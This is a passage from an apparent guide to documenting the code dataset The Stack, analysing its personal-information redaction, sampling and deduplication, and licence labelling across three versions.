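| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, 2015 | Contest C++ | 1,600 | 8 files | 94% correct |
| Dipongkor and colleagues, 2025 | LeetCode C++ | 142 | Uneven | 64% correct |
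| Choi and colleagues, 2025 | GitHub C++ | 500 | 1 file | 65% correct |
| Choi and colleagues, 2025 | GitHub Java | 686 | 1 file | 68.7% correct |
| Ravich and Fire, 2026 | Linux kernel commits | No fixed list | None | ROC AUC 0.93 |

All of these experiments are far smaller than GitHub. With a million candidates, the tournament of Choi and colleagues would take about 91,000 prompts to attribute one piece of code, and each extra round could eliminate the right person. Nobody should claim in a datasheet that style identifies everyone in a dataset of 173 million repositories.

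Coding style reveals nothing new about who most people in The Stack are, because their account names are already there. It matters for people who keep an anonymous account alongside one in their own name, since matching styles could link the two. The Stack makes this attack easier because it is an enormous collection of code samples labelled by account, which is the reference material the method needs. If a team strips the paths from The Stack and publishes the files as anonymous, anyone can search the original for a line of the text and find the account.

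### How redaction works

According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), BigCode redacted its data before training mainly because removing specific information from a trained model remains an unsolved problem.

Testing a detector requires files in which people have already marked the right answers. Ben Allal and colleagues built the first such benchmark. They took 4,000 files in 11 programming languages and used existing detection tools to select 400 that probably contained personal information. Twelve BigCode members marked up these files, one person to a file, and another reviewed the marks. The files contained 214 email addresses, 99 IP addresses and 34 keys.

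Ben Allal and colleagues detected emails and IP addresses mostly with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe what such items look like, and keys with an off-the-shelf scanner. Precision, the share of detected items that really were personal information, and recall, the share of real items that were detected, both exceeded 90 percent for emails and 80 percent for IP addresses. For keys, precision was almost 80 percent but recall was just above 50 percent, so nearly half of the keys stayed in the files. The recall figures are probably too high, because similar tools had chosen the files used to measure recall. Names, usernames and passwords were left for later.

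The larger benchmark corrected some of this. Li and colleagues recruited 1,399 crowdworkers in 35 countries to mark up samples of about 50 lines in 31 languages. About 7,100 samples were preselected in a similar way and 5,100 were drawn at random. The version BigCode released has 12,099 samples, according to BigCode's *PII dataset*. The workers marked 22,950 items, and Li and colleagues then trained a detector, StarPII, to recognise them. They first trained it on 18,000 further files labelled by other models, which helped it recognise keys and passwords because people had marked few of those.

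The last column of the table follows from the recall figures and shows how many of every 1,000 real items would remain.

| Kind of information | Items in the test set | Precision | Recall | Remaining per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1,742 | 97.7% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Names | 1,298 | 86.5% | 97.4% | 26 |
| Passwords | 148 | 70.9% | 96.0% | 40 |
| IP addresses | 521 | 90.1% | 93.9% | 61 |
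| Keys | 118 | 62.4% | 80.8% | 192 |
| Usernames | 346 | 52.2% | 74.8% | 1,000, because BigCode did not redact them |

StarPII detected keys far better than the older tools, which had a recall of 49 percent and a precision below 4 percent on the same test. The Governance Card reports a single F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 90 percent for the detector. This does not show that the F1 score was 98 percent for emails and 70 percent for keys. A datasheet should give the figures for each kind of item and the number of test items behind them, which was 118 for keys.

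StarPII detected usernames so poorly, often mistaking parts of file paths for them, that Li and colleagues excluded them from redaction. The documentation of the later versions is inconsistent on this point. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, list usernames among the things StarPII removed from source code, but say in the same paragraph that they kept the earlier redaction logic. Hugging Face's card for the third version describes the method as the same as for the second and does not list usernames. Usernames inside files therefore most likely remain in both the second and third versions.

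After measuring recall, Li and colleagues added rules to reduce false alarms, and these rules let more real information through. The detector now ignores passwords of fewer than four characters, keys of fewer than nine, and any name without a space. It therefore leaves "Priya" in a comment that thanks her, and presumably also leaves full names in Chinese or Japanese characters, which people normally write without a space.

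StarPII has no category for phone numbers or postal addresses, although the preview of the training release includes two personal portfolios, which might contain them. Newer detectors, including OpenAI's Privacy Filter, cover both. Privacy Filter is made for ordinary text, so it would need testing on code, but a benchmark for that already exists. Hugging Face used StarPII, which dates from 2023, for a dataset it released in July 2026.

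### What a given recall leaves behind

Even a detector with 97 percent recall can miss many items in a large dataset. If a corpus contains N real items and the detector has recall R, it misses N × (1 − R) of them. Hugging Face has not published how many email addresses it found in the third version. Suppose, for illustration, that there was one for each of the 173 million repositories in the training release. At a recall of 98.9 percent, about 1.9 million addresses would remain.

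A creator can estimate how many identifiers the detector missed by counting placeholders. If the detector replaced D items with precision P and recall R, then about D × P of them were real, and it missed roughly D × P × (1 − R) / R. For every million strings that StarPII replaced as names, about 865,000 were real names and 135,000 were not, and about 23,000 real names remain in the files. StarPII did worse on keys, leaving about 148,000 real keys in place and replacing 376,000 harmless strings for every million replacements.

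In the SantaCoder search, Ben Allal and colleagues found about 8.5 million items in 64 million Python, Java and JavaScript files. If precision and recall had both been 90 percent for all of them, the tools would have missed about 850,000 items. At the precision and recall for keys, they would have missed as many real items as they caught, close to 7 million. The actual number missed in that early redaction lies between these two figures and depends on how many of the items found were keys.

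Counting items understates the risk to a particular person. Many programmers put the same name or address in every file they write, and one surviving copy is enough to identify them. If a name appears in 50 files and the detector's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 50 is 0.974 to the power of 50, or about 27 percent. For an email address it is about 59 percent. Misses probably aren't independent, since the detector is likely to treat identical headers the same way, so a person's name may well be removed from every file or from none. Even so, a prolific author clearly can't rely on the 97 percent detection rate for single names.

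These estimates also carry over errors from the benchmark. When Li and colleagues checked 300 of the annotated files, they found that the crowdworkers had missed 11 percent of the names. If StarPII missed the same names, its true recall for names would be closer to 87 percent than 97. Most of the benchmark files were also chosen because they probably contained personal information. Ordinary files contain less of it, so false alarms will make up a larger share of the detections, and the placeholder method will tend to overestimate how many items are left. The estimates are accurate to about an order of magnitude, which is still more information than most datasheets give.

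### Names in copyright headers

A name in a copyright header differs from a name in a customer list because the author put it there to claim the work. Li and colleagues had the crowdworkers label header names separately, on the grounds that authors usually provide them voluntarily and that the names may not need masking.

The detector, StarPII, could not reliably tell names in headers from other names, so Li and colleagues merged the categories and trained it on names in general. The training and test sets together contain 5,145 names, more than the 2,795 that the workers had marked outside headers, which confirms that header names were included. None of the later rules exempts headers, and Lozhkov and colleagues and Hugging Face both say that they kept the method. According to this documentation, the training release of the third version replaces a name in a copyright header whenever the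 detector finds it. A reader can check this by searching the release for lines that contain both the word "copyright" and a name placeholder.

Replacing names in copyright notices with placeholders does some harm to the people it is meant to protect. Permissive licences generally require anyone who passes on the code to keep the copyright notice, and a notice with a placeholder for a name credits no one. A simple rule might have preserved these names where the model could not, for example by leaving names alone on any line that contains the word "copyright". It would be better to move the whole header out of the text and into a separate field beside the licence. Users could then credit the author, and the name would stay out of the training text.

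### Attribution against anonymity

In the training release, the detector therefore removes a person's name from the file, but the row keeps their account name. Hugging Face explains that it supplies the path, the commit ID and the detected licences so that users can meet the licence terms, including attribution. This conflicts with removing names, because a dataset that lets users credit each code author has to make those authors identifiable.

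The compromise can fail because the path doesn't always identify a file's author. When near-deduplication has kept a popular project's copy of a file, only the header identifies the original author, so redacting the name there leaves the file credited to the project that copied it.

The full release undoes the redaction because it has the same files before any replacement, under the same repository paths and file names. Anyone can look up a file's path there and read the text that a placeholder replaced. For most files GitHub would serve as well, but the full release will still have the text after the owner has removed it from the file or deleted the repository. The full release also lists every repository in which each distinct file occurs, so an unusual file that someone uploaded under two accounts links the two accounts.

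The second version had a similar gap, since users fetched the files themselves from Software Heritage. A maintainer explained on the dataset's Hugging Face discussion page that the team had removed names, emails and keys before training its own models, but that the original files still contained them. BigCode has been more careful with its tools, although the raw files offer far more material to anyone hunting for secrets. It keeps the annotated benchmark behind an access form, and in another Hugging Face discussion it defended StarPII's restrictive terms by pointing out that a detector of secrets can also help people hunt for them.

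Redaction is still useful because it keeps most email addresses and many keys out of the training text, where a model might learn and repeat them. It also protects people who appear in someone else's files and have no account name in the row. Even this protection depends on how users feed the data to a model. Lozhkov and colleagues put the repository's name in front of the code in half of their training examples. If a team uses the full path for this name, account names enter the training text regardless of what the detector removed from the files.

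It would be possible to give up attribution for anonymity, by dropping the paths and IDs and withholding the full release. That would leave users unable to credit anyone, and code authors unable to check whether their work is included. It wouldn't deliver anonymity either, as long as the same code is searchable on GitHub. Keeping the account names seems the better choice for code that people published openly, but only if the creators say plainly that they made it. In particular, a datasheet should say "redacted" and never "anonymised". For the third version's training release, an adequate answer to the question about identifying individuals could be this short:

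> People can be identified directly, because every row gives the GitHub account that held the repository and many account names are people's real names. The commit ID leads to further details on GitHub. A detector replaced names, email addresses, passwords, keys and IP addresses inside the files, including names in copyright headers. In tests it missed about 3 percent of names, 1 percent of email addresses and 19 percent of keys, and it does not cover phone numbers, postal addresses or one-word names. Usernames inside files remain. The full release contains the same files without replacements. Some files name people who wrote none of the code.

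## Describing how the code was collected and sampled

The way creators find and filter code affects which people their dataset exposes, so Gebru and colleagues ask how and when the data was collected and whether the sample represents the larger set. Mined code is always a sample, even when the goal is to copy all of GitHub, because owners delete repositories, downloads fail and filters discard files.

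An answer is good enough if an outsider could use it to work out why a particular public repository is in the dataset or missing from it. For code, that takes five things:

- the sampling frame, meaning the list of repositories that the miner tried to copy, with its source and dates
- the selection rules that a repository, branch or file had to pass, with their numerical limits
- the snapshot date, or the first and last days of the crawl if it took longer
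- the commit identifier of each repository, so that users can find the exact state that the crawler copied
- the losses, as a count of what went into each step and what came out

A team has to record the losses as it goes, because outsiders can rarely reconstruct them later. BigCode did this well for the first version of The Stack.

### The first version as a funnel

Kocetkov and colleagues compiled their list of repositories by extracting every repository name from GH Archive's records between 1 January 2015 and 31 March 2022, which gave them 220.92 million names. GH Archive logs events such as forks and comments on issues, so the list covers repositories with public activity in that period. It omits a project that someone uploaded in 2013 and never touched again, and it may include a renamed project twice.

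Between November 2021 and June 2022, the team tried to copy every repository on the list and succeeded with 137.36 million, or 62 percent. Kocetkov and colleagues explain that owners had deleted some of the others or made them private. Hugging Face's *the stack dedup*, the card for the deduplicated release, gives only deletion as a reason. A crawler can't easily tell deleted repositories from private ones, since GitHub returns the same "not found" page for both.

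| Step | What remained | Size | Kept from the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in GH Archive | 220.92 million repositories | | |
| Copied successfully | 137.36 million repositories | | 62% of repositories |
| Files in those repositories | 51.76 billion files | | |
| Distinct files | 5.28 billion files | 92.4 TB | 10% of files |
| Files in 30 chosen languages | 1.63 billion files | 29.6 TB | 31% of files |
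| Permissive licence | 317 million files | 3.1 TB | 19% of files, 11% of volume |
| After near-deduplication | 195 million files | 1.45 TB | 61% of files, 46% of volume |

About one distinct file in 27 remained after filtering. Removing exact duplicates lost little content, since one copy of each file stayed. The licence filter removed far more, even though it kept any file that appeared in at least one permissively licensed repository. Before these steps, the team had dropped binary files, such as images and compiled programs, and most files over one megabyte.

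Outsiders can use a table like this to catch mistakes. In the breakdown by language, near-deduplication removed 47 percent of the C++ files but only 4 percent of their volume, whereas Python lost 36 percent of its files and 58 percent of its volume. The 186 gigabytes listed for the remaining C++ files is probably an error, since Lozhkov and colleagues later reported 51 gigabytes for a similar number of deduplicated C++ files from the first version. If they are right, the final total of 1.45 terabytes is too high by nearly a tenth.

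Gebru and colleagues also ask how creators validated their collection mechanisms, and Kocetkov and colleagues give a good example of an easy test. They tried to compile 10,000 of the Python files, and only 0.7 percent failed because of syntax errors. A crawler that damaged files, or a program that labelled other languages as Python, would have produced many more failures.

### How the later versions differ

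For the second version, BigCode used the Software Heritage archive as it stood on 6 September 2023 rather than doing its own crawl. Lozhkov and colleagues took the latest commit on the main branch of every GitHub repository in the archive. BigCode counts 104.2 million repositories and 3.28 billion distinct files. That is fewer repositories than in the first version, perhaps because the team merged repositories with identical contents, which would include unchanged forks.

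For the third version, Hugging Face went back to GitHub and combined GH Archive's list with a Software Heritage table dated 18 May 2025, since each source can fill gaps in the other. The crawler took only the default branch and skipped forks with fewer than five stars. The dataset therefore lacks work that existed only on other branches, as well as forks that continued an abandoned project but had fewer than five stars. The crawler also dropped files over 5 megabytes and took at most a million files from each repository.

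| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | GH Archive, January 2015 to March 2022 | GitHub repositories in Software Heritage, September 2023 | GH Archive and Software Heritage combined |
| Date of the copies | November 2021 to June 2022 | Software Heritage's last visit to each repository | Up to 7 August 2025 |
| Repositories copied | 137.36 million | 104.2 million | 224 million |
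| Largest file | 1 MB, with exceptions | 10 MB | 5 MB |
| Near-duplicate threshold | 0.85 | 0.7, within each language | 0.7, across all languages |

The full release of the third version lists 43.9 billion files, but 28.3 billion of them have no content. Hugging Face reports that the crawler never captured 13.5 billion of these, because they were binary, too large or not regular files. The other 14.8 billion were text in which the software could not recognise a programming language. Only 15.6 billion entries, a little over a third, come with code. Hugging Face calls the empty entries stubs and keeps their paths, so anyone who needs the missing files can find them on GitHub. Other miners should keep stubs too, because they take up almost no storage and let users see exactly which files are missing.

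The first step of the funnel is much less well documented. Hugging Face gives neither the length of the combined list nor the number of repositories the crawler failed to copy, so readers can't calculate a figure to compare with the first version's 62 percent. They also can't tell whether the 43.9 billion includes files under non-permissive licences. Hugging Face describes the stubs and other entries as a complete listing of every repository, but also writes that it excluded those files from both releases.

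Most of the rules in the third version are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. Two are less transparent. The team capped XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript at a fixed number of bytes each, and randomly subsampled any repository larger than 1.5 gigabytes. Gebru and colleagues want creators to report sampling probabilities, but the card gives neither those nor the byte limits.

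Near-deduplication reduced the corpus from 113.7 to 99.3 terabytes, and the quality rules and caps then reduced it to 15.9. A user who finds that some kind of code is scarce in the training release should check the rules first, since they remove, for example, web pages with little visible text and most files with a line longer than 1,000 characters.

### How near-deduplication works

Exact duplicates are easy to find because identical files have the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. But changing the year in a copied file's copyright notice changes the hash completely. Miners want to catch these copies too. According to *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode*, models tend to repeat training text word for word when it contains many duplicates, and copies of test problems in the training data can make a model's results look better than they are.

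To measure how similar two files are, a program can break each into overlapping runs of five tokens and treat the runs as a set. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two files have 100 distinct runs each and share 85 of them, they contain 115 distinct runs together, so their similarity is 85/115, or 0.74. Under the third version's threshold of 0.7 they are near-duplicates, and the training release keeps at most one. Under the first version's threshold of 0.85, both stay. Files of this length must share at least 83 runs to count as duplicates at 0.7, and at least 92 at 0.85. A datasheet should also give the length of the runs, because the same threshold is stricter for longer runs. Changing one word can alter five runs of five tokens but only one single-word item.

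Comparing every file with every other is infeasible, since the 317 million permissively licensed files of the first version alone make about 50 quadrillion pairs. MinHash instead gives each file a short signature. A function puts all possible runs into a random order, and the program records which of the file's runs comes first. The chance that two files have the same first run equals their Jaccard similarity, because every run in either file is equally likely to come first, and the files match only if that run is in both.

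In the first and third versions, the program repeated this with 256 different orders and used the share of matches as its estimate of J. The estimate has a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/256), or about 0.03 near the threshold of 0.7. A pair with a true similarity of 0.68 therefore has nearly one chance in four of being classed as duplicates.

A second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, sorts the signatures into buckets so that similar files probably share one, and the program considers only pairs of files in the same bucket. In the third version, Hugging Face also checked the estimated similarity of each candidate pair. It writes that this leaves no false positives, which is true except for errors in the estimate.

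Linking the pairs into clusters can also group files that are not near-duplicates. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same cluster, even if A and C have much less in common. This could easily happen with coursework, where students start from one template and gradually move away from it. Kocetkov and colleagues guarded against this by making sure that every file in a cluster resembled at least one that they kept. The third version's training release keeps one file per cluster, so it may lose code that has no near-duplicate in the dataset, unless Hugging Face also checked the finished clusters, which is unclear from the release's description.

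### Which copy stays

The creators also have to decide which file to keep from each cluster of near-duplicates. For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues preferred files from repositories with more stars and forks, to keep more projects intact. Hugging Face ranks files by their repository's stars, then its forks, then whether the licence is permissive, and finally the repository's age.

Popular projects therefore keep most of their files, while small ones lose any file they share with a more popular project. Hugging Face describes each row of the training release as a full repository, which is misleading. One repository in the preview, a navigation-bar exercise, has a single file, written for React, a library for building web pages. A working React project needs several other files, including a list of the software it depends on, and deduplication or the quality rules presumably removed them.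 About 51 million repositories in the full release have no files in the training release.

The order of the rules also affects authors whose repositories have no stars, who are probably the majority. Suppose a student publishes a script without a licence and a classmate copies it into an MIT-licensed repository. If neither repository has stars or forks, the dataset keeps the classmate's copy and labels it permissive, although the student never gave permission. Putting age before licence would credit the right person more often, but not always, since someone can copy a file into a repository older than the one it came from.

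### The bug in the second version

*Fresh Data for Coding Models* does not report how many files the second version's deduplication bug wrongly discarded. The published sizes give some idea of the possible scale, since near-deduplication removed 52 percent of the second version's volume and only 13 percent of the third's. But it also removed 54 percent of the first version's permissive code, even though that version's threshold should have let more files through. The bug is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the second and third versions. The third version may contain more large files that nobody copied.

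The bug's effect depends on which files it removed as well as how many. If it removed files at random, the second version is a smaller but otherwise fair sample of what BigCode meant to include. If it mostly removed short files or files in particular languages, BigCode trained the StarCoder2 models on a distorted sample. The second version's datasheet should include an erratum describing which files the bug removed, even though a newer version exists, because people still use the old one.

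The bug is also a reason not to treat the versions as a record of GitHub's growth. Between the second and third versions, the training set grew about ninefold in tokens while the number of repositories roughly doubled, so much of the increase must come from changes in method.

### Languages, English and missing projects

All three dataset cards include a warning that common programming languages are over-represented compared with niche ones, but whether they are depends on what the sample is supposed to represent. JavaScript is common in the dataset because it is common on GitHub. If the sample is meant to represent GitHub, the first version's licence filter favoured Scala, a niche language, whose share of files rose from 0.37 to 0.83 percent. JavaScript's share fell slightly, from 12.8 to 12.4 percent, and in the third version it may be lower than on GitHub because of the cap.

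The next table, calculated from the figures of Kocetkov and colleagues, gives the share of each language that passed the first version's licence filter.

| Language | Share of volume kept | Share of files kept |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | 1% | 12% |
| TypeScript | 3% | 26% |
| HTML | 8% | 12% |
| Python | 26% | 22% |
| Go | 44% | 52% |
| Rust | 51% | 49% |
| All 30 languages | 11% | 19% |

Kocetkov and colleagues report that SQL, Batchfile and TypeScript are less likely to have a permissive licence, with under 4 percent against an average of 10 percent. For TypeScript this is true only by volume, because its permissively licensed share by number of files is above average. The average TypeScript file was about 55 kilobytes before the licence filter and 7 kilobytes after it, so the filter must have removed some very large files, perhaps generated by software. A datasheet that reports only volumes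 would mislead readers about how TypeScript programmers license their work.

For the third version, Hugging Face repeats the warning about licences but gives no new figures. The old percentages do not apply, because the first version required a permissive licence, while the later two also include files with no licence. A creator who reuses the text of an earlier card should measure any figures in it again.

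Most of the comments are in English, though the evidence is thin. Kocetkov and colleagues ran language-detection software on the comments and built-in documentation of 10,000 Python files and found that 94 percent were in English. Elsewhere in the paper they report that 96 percent of the data is in English, possibly because they measured volume there. They warn that the software makes mistakes because documentation often includes code with English keywords. A fifth of the files had hardly any text to classify. The sample also came from permissively licensed code, so the share of English may differ across GitHub as a whole. For the later versions, BigCode and Hugging Face write only that most of the text is English.

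Deleted projects are missing from the first and third versions because the crawlers could copy only what was still public. They were more likely to appear in the second version, which came from an archive that preserves code after it disappears from GitHub, but BigCode removed repositories that were no longer reachable in release 2.1.0. Recently, release 1.3 of the first version also removed repositories of users and organisations that have since left GitHub, according to the changelog kept by Kocetkov and colleagues.

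People don't delete repositories at random. They may be tidying up old coursework before a job search, taking down code that exposed a password, or moving a project that has started to make money. A sample of the repositories that remain probably has a smaller share of such code than GitHub did at any one time. Researchers who study why projects fail should be especially careful with such a sample.

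### When the code was written

The question on timeframe covers both when the code was collected and when it was written, which can be years apart. The ten repositories in Hugging Face's preview have dates between July 2015 and September 2024, and any of them could contain older code that someone copied in.

A crawl date is often less precise than it sounds. Hugging Face writes that the third version reflects GitHub as of 7 August 2025, the day the crawl finished. If the team completed its list of repositories before starting, the crawl began no earlier than 18 May, and some copies could be more than two months older than others. For the second version, 6 September 2023 is only the latest possible date, because Software Heritage visits repositories periodically and may have last visited some of them long before. BigCode handles this well by recording each repository's visit date separately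 from its commit date.

The third version has a timestamp for each file, which Hugging Face warns is only as accurate as GitHub's metadata. When Git, the software that records a project's history, packs a commit into an archive, it normally stamps every file with the time of that commit. The crawler downloaded archives of this kind, so the timestamp is probably the date of the repository's last change. A file from 2015 may therefore be dated 2025 because someone corrected a spelling mistake in another file. A user can test this by checking whether all the files in one row of the dataset share one timestamp.

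For the third version, a short answer to the question on timeframe might look like this:

> The crawl ran from [date] to 7 August 2025. Each row gives the commit that we copied. The code can date from any time before we copied it, in some cases decades earlier. The file timestamps probably show when the repository last changed, so they should not be used to date individual files.

### Code that AI wrote

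Dates matter more now that AI models write so much code. The timestamps in the third version allow only a partial comparison of code from before and after coding assistants became common. If a repository's last commit predates the assistants, people almost certainly wrote its code, provided the programmer's computer had the right date. If the last commit is later, a person or a model could have written any particular file. For a full comparison, researchers would have to use the commit identifiers to fetch each project's history from GitHub.

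A crawl made today would contain far more AI-written code than the one that ended in August 2025. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests that began as an agent's draft in September 2026, roughly six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes. Commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. Agents drafted some 40 percent of September's pull requests, but their share of the code in a new crawl would be different, because many small projects never use pull requests and the crawl would also include everything people wrote in earlier years.

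The proportion of AI-written code also depends on the unit of sampling. DeVault (2026), in *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, writes that "vibe-coded" projects, in which an AI model does nearly all the programming, tend to have larger codebases and more frequent commits, and that people often abandon them. DeVault was not a neutral observer, having written this to explain why SourceHut, a smaller rival of GitHub, had decided to restrict such projects. But if this is right, a dataset of commits will contain a larger share of AI-written code than a dataset that counts each repository once. The share in a dataset measured in tokens will be between the two or higher still, depending on the size of the projects.

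A miner can't reliably remove AI-written code, but can report some evidence of it. Some projects contain instruction files for coding agents, and some commit messages name the assistant that helped. Counting these would give a lower bound on AI use, since many people who use AI leave neither. In the third version, only the instruction files could be counted, because it has no commit messages.

The choice of website also affects the sample. In July 2026, members of Codeberg, a code-hosting site run by an association, voted 358 to 144 to prohibit vibe-coded projects (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026, *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*). A miner who wants code written by people might prefer Codeberg to GitHub, but the sample would then consist largely of code by programmers who care about free software and dislike AI. In a separate vote, the members approved a statement that Codeberg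 will not use its users' code to train models.

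## Stating what licences allow

Users also need to know what they may do with the code. The datasheet's two distribution questions on licences and third-party restrictions cover this, and creators should link to the terms or reproduce them. For mined code, the third parties are the millions of people who wrote it, most of whom seem never to have stated any terms.

### One licence for the collection, another for each file

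Hugging Face released the third version of The Stack under the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), a database licence that covers rights in the collection and leaves the contents under their existing terms. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* describes the licence as permitting any use, commercial or not, that credits the source. That is true of the collection, but Hugging Face can't license code it didn't write, and it tells users on the dataset card to follow the original licence of any code they use.

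Suppose a company copies a function from The Stack into a product. Crediting The Stack satisfies ODC-By. If the function came from an MIT-licensed project, the company must also include the MIT licence and the author's copyright notice. If it came from a project with no licence, giving credit does not give the company permission to use it.

BigCode wrote its own terms of use for the first version, which also require users to follow the original licences. ScanCode LicenseDB's *HuggingFace The Stack TOS 2023-07* reproduces the terms and classifies them as "Copyleft Limited", probably because anyone who shares the dataset has to pass them on. Hugging Face detected licences for the third version with ScanCode, which uses LicenseDB as its catalogue. By that method, a repository containing the first version's terms would not count as permissive. A team that builds on the first version has to check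 these terms as well as the licences on the files.

### How software finds a licence

For the first version of The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues labelled whole repositories. GH Archive recorded a licence for 26.4 million of them, because the owner had chosen one through GitHub's website. For the other 110.9 million, the team used a program that found files resembling a licence and listed possible licences for each, with confidence scores. The team counted a repository as permissive only if the most likely licence for every such file was permissive.

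Kocetkov and colleagues found no licence for 112.5 million repositories, or 82 percent, and left them out. MIT accounted for 9.6 percent and Apache 2.0 for 2.7 percent. The figures don't quite agree, since more repositories lacked a licence than the program examined. This may be because GitHub recorded some licences as "other", which would not have matched anything on the team's list. The same table lists version 3 of the GPL under five names, with about half a million repositories each, probably the same ones counted five times. Anyone who puts such a table in a datasheet should merge the names first.

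For the second and third versions, the teams labelled individual files. ScanCode reads files whose names suggest legal text, such as LICENSE, COPYING, NOTICE or README. Any licence it finds applies to all files in the same folder and the folders below it. A file covered by several licences is labelled with all of them. A file counts as permissive if at least one of its licences is permissive and none is non-permissive.

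| | Version 1 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | The repository | Each file, through its folder |
| Project under MIT with one GPL folder | Whole project left out | Only the GPL folder left out |
| Same file in several projects | Kept if one of them is permissive | Kept if one of them is permissive or has no licence |
| No licence found | Left out | Kept, with the label "no_license" |

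Labelling by folder is more precise, but the software still misses many licences. According to Hugging Face's description, ScanCode doesn't read licence notices at the top of ordinary source files. A C file with a GPL header therefore gets the label "no_license" and stays in the dataset if its repository has no licence file, and it gets the label "permissive" if someone pasted it into an MIT project. Anyone can look for such cases by searching the release for "GNU General Public License". Many projects also declare their licence only in a package file such as package.json, which isn't among the file names that Hugging Face lists. If a README mentions a GPL tool, a permissive project could also wrongly lose all its files.

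### Wrong labels

Even when the software identifies a licence correctly, a person has to decide whether it is permissive. The first version wrongly classed MPL, LGPL and EPL as permissive. Under these weak copyleft licences, roughly speaking, changes to the licensed files must stay under the same licence, but the rest of a program need not. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, release 1.1 corrected the mistake and extended the list of permissive licences to 193. The team now relied on ratings from the Blue Oak Council, a group of lawyers, instead of its own judgement.

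The only published figure for the affected files is for Python. The share may well have been higher in Java, because EPL is the licence of the Eclipse project, whose software is largely in Java. A datasheet should name and date the list of permissive licences it relies on, so that outsiders can spot this kind of mistake.

Other labels are wrong because programmers copy files between projects without always copying the licence. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured how often this affected the second version of The Stack. For each file in the dataset, they searched World of Code, a research archive of the commit history of nearly all public open-source projects, for the project that first committed an identical file. They treated that project as the file's origin and compared its licence with the label in The Stack.

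Of the 582.9 million distinct files examined, 90.3 million, or 15 percent, had appeared in more than one project. For 60.9 million of these, The Stack listed a repository other than the one where the file originated. The table below shows what happened to the licences of those 60.9 million files.

| Label in The Stack | Licence of the project of origin | Files |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.6 million |
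| Permissive | Permissive | 11.8 million |
| Permissive | None | 10.3 million |
| None | Permissive | 9.3 million |
| None | Restrictive | 1.9 million |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1.0 million |

The 2.9 million files from projects with restrictive licences are the most worrying, though they make up only about half a percent of the files Jahanshahi and Mockus examined. Permissive labels look less reliable than that small share suggests, because in a group of 23.1 million files with such labels, only about half came from a permissively licensed project.

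These are not counts of violations, because an author can properly move code to a new repository under a new licence, and this method would treat the new label as wrong. Jahanshahi and Mockus also assumed that a project's licence covers all its files, which they acknowledge is sometimes false. But the method finds only identical files, so it treats a copy with even one changed character as an original, and the true number of copied files must be higher. The third version uses the same licence procedure with newer tools, so I expect similar errors there.

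### Code without a licence

Files with no detected licence are the hardest case because users have no licence terms to rely on. GitHub's terms let other users view and fork public code on the site, but that permission doesn't clearly extend to a dataset hosted elsewhere. Anyone who copies the code to another site depends on a copyright exception, such as fair use in the United States, and these exceptions vary by country and purpose.

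The label "no_license" covers code from developers who never thought about licences, some who deliberately reserved their rights, and some who chose a licence that the software missed. Jahanshahi and Mockus traced 37.8 million unlabelled files to another project. About a quarter of these came from a project with a permissive licence, and 5 percent from one with a restrictive licence. A datasheet should therefore explain that the label means no licence was detected.

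BigCode began to keep files without a licence in the second version of The Stack, where it labels each file either "permissive" or "no_license". Kocetkov and colleagues had called the choice of permissive licences their first step towards giving developers control over their code. Oddly, the new rule leaves out GPL code, which everyone has permission to copy on certain conditions, but includes code that nobody has been given permission to copy.

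In the experiments for the first version, small Python models trained only on permissively licensed code matched the published results of earlier models, but models trained on code under all licences performed much better.

After the change, "permissively licensed" describes only the first version of The Stack, but the old description has persisted. Jahanshahi and Mockus describe the second version as having "permissive licensing" early in their paper, and only later explain that it includes code without a licence. Hugging Face publishes a breakdown by licence in separate data files, but neither card for the third version gives the share of files with each label. The datasheet should give that share, since a company's lawyers will probably ask for it first.

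For a user who wants only permissive code, it is better to filter the full release by licence label first and then remove duplicates with the group numbers that Hugging Face supplies. In the training release, deduplication may have kept an unlicensed copy from a popular project and removed a permissive near-duplicate, so filtering that release by licence would lose both.

Common Pile has already filtered *Stack V2* to keep only code from openly licensed repositories, and it records each document's licence. If a repository has several licences, all of them must be on the Blue Oak list. The filtering relies on BigCode's licence detection, though, so a GPL file in an MIT project could still be included.

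### The duty to keep notices

The MIT licence requires the copyright notice and the licence text to be included in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. Whole files in a dataset are copies, and The Stack does not keep all the notices.

In the third version's training release, redaction removes names from file headers, and near-deduplication has probably removed most licence files. The MIT licence is about 170 words long, and two projects' copies usually differ only in the year and the name. Their similarity is about 0.9, well above the 0.7 threshold, so near-deduplication should reduce millions of MIT licence files to roughly one, with one person's name on it. Users then have to find each project's notice on GitHub through the path and commit ID, which fails if the owner has deleted the repository.

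Even the path can lead users to credit the wrong project. According to the dataset's Hugging Face card, the deduplicated release of the first version lists a file found in several suitable repositories only under the one that comes first alphabetically.

A complainant on the second version's discussion page, *Legal issue(s)*, argues that dataset creators cannot leave this duty to their users. The complainant reasons that a permissive licence grants rights only to people who follow its terms, so anyone who distributes the code without the notices has no right to copy it. The complaint wrongly names Software Heritage as the maker of the dataset. It also fits the second version poorly, because BigCode released identifiers and not the files, but it fits the third much better, because Hugging Face distributes the contents itself. A possible defence is that the path and commit ID make each notice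 easy to find, but the MIT licence requires people to include the notice, and a pointer to it is arguably not enough.

Keeping the notices would take little storage. If 18 percent of the 173 million repositories in the training release have a licence, as in the first version, there would be about 31 million licence files. At roughly a kilobyte each, they would total 31 gigabytes, or 0.2 percent of the release. Hugging Face could store them in a separate table and exclude it from training.

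### Whether a trained model breaks the licence

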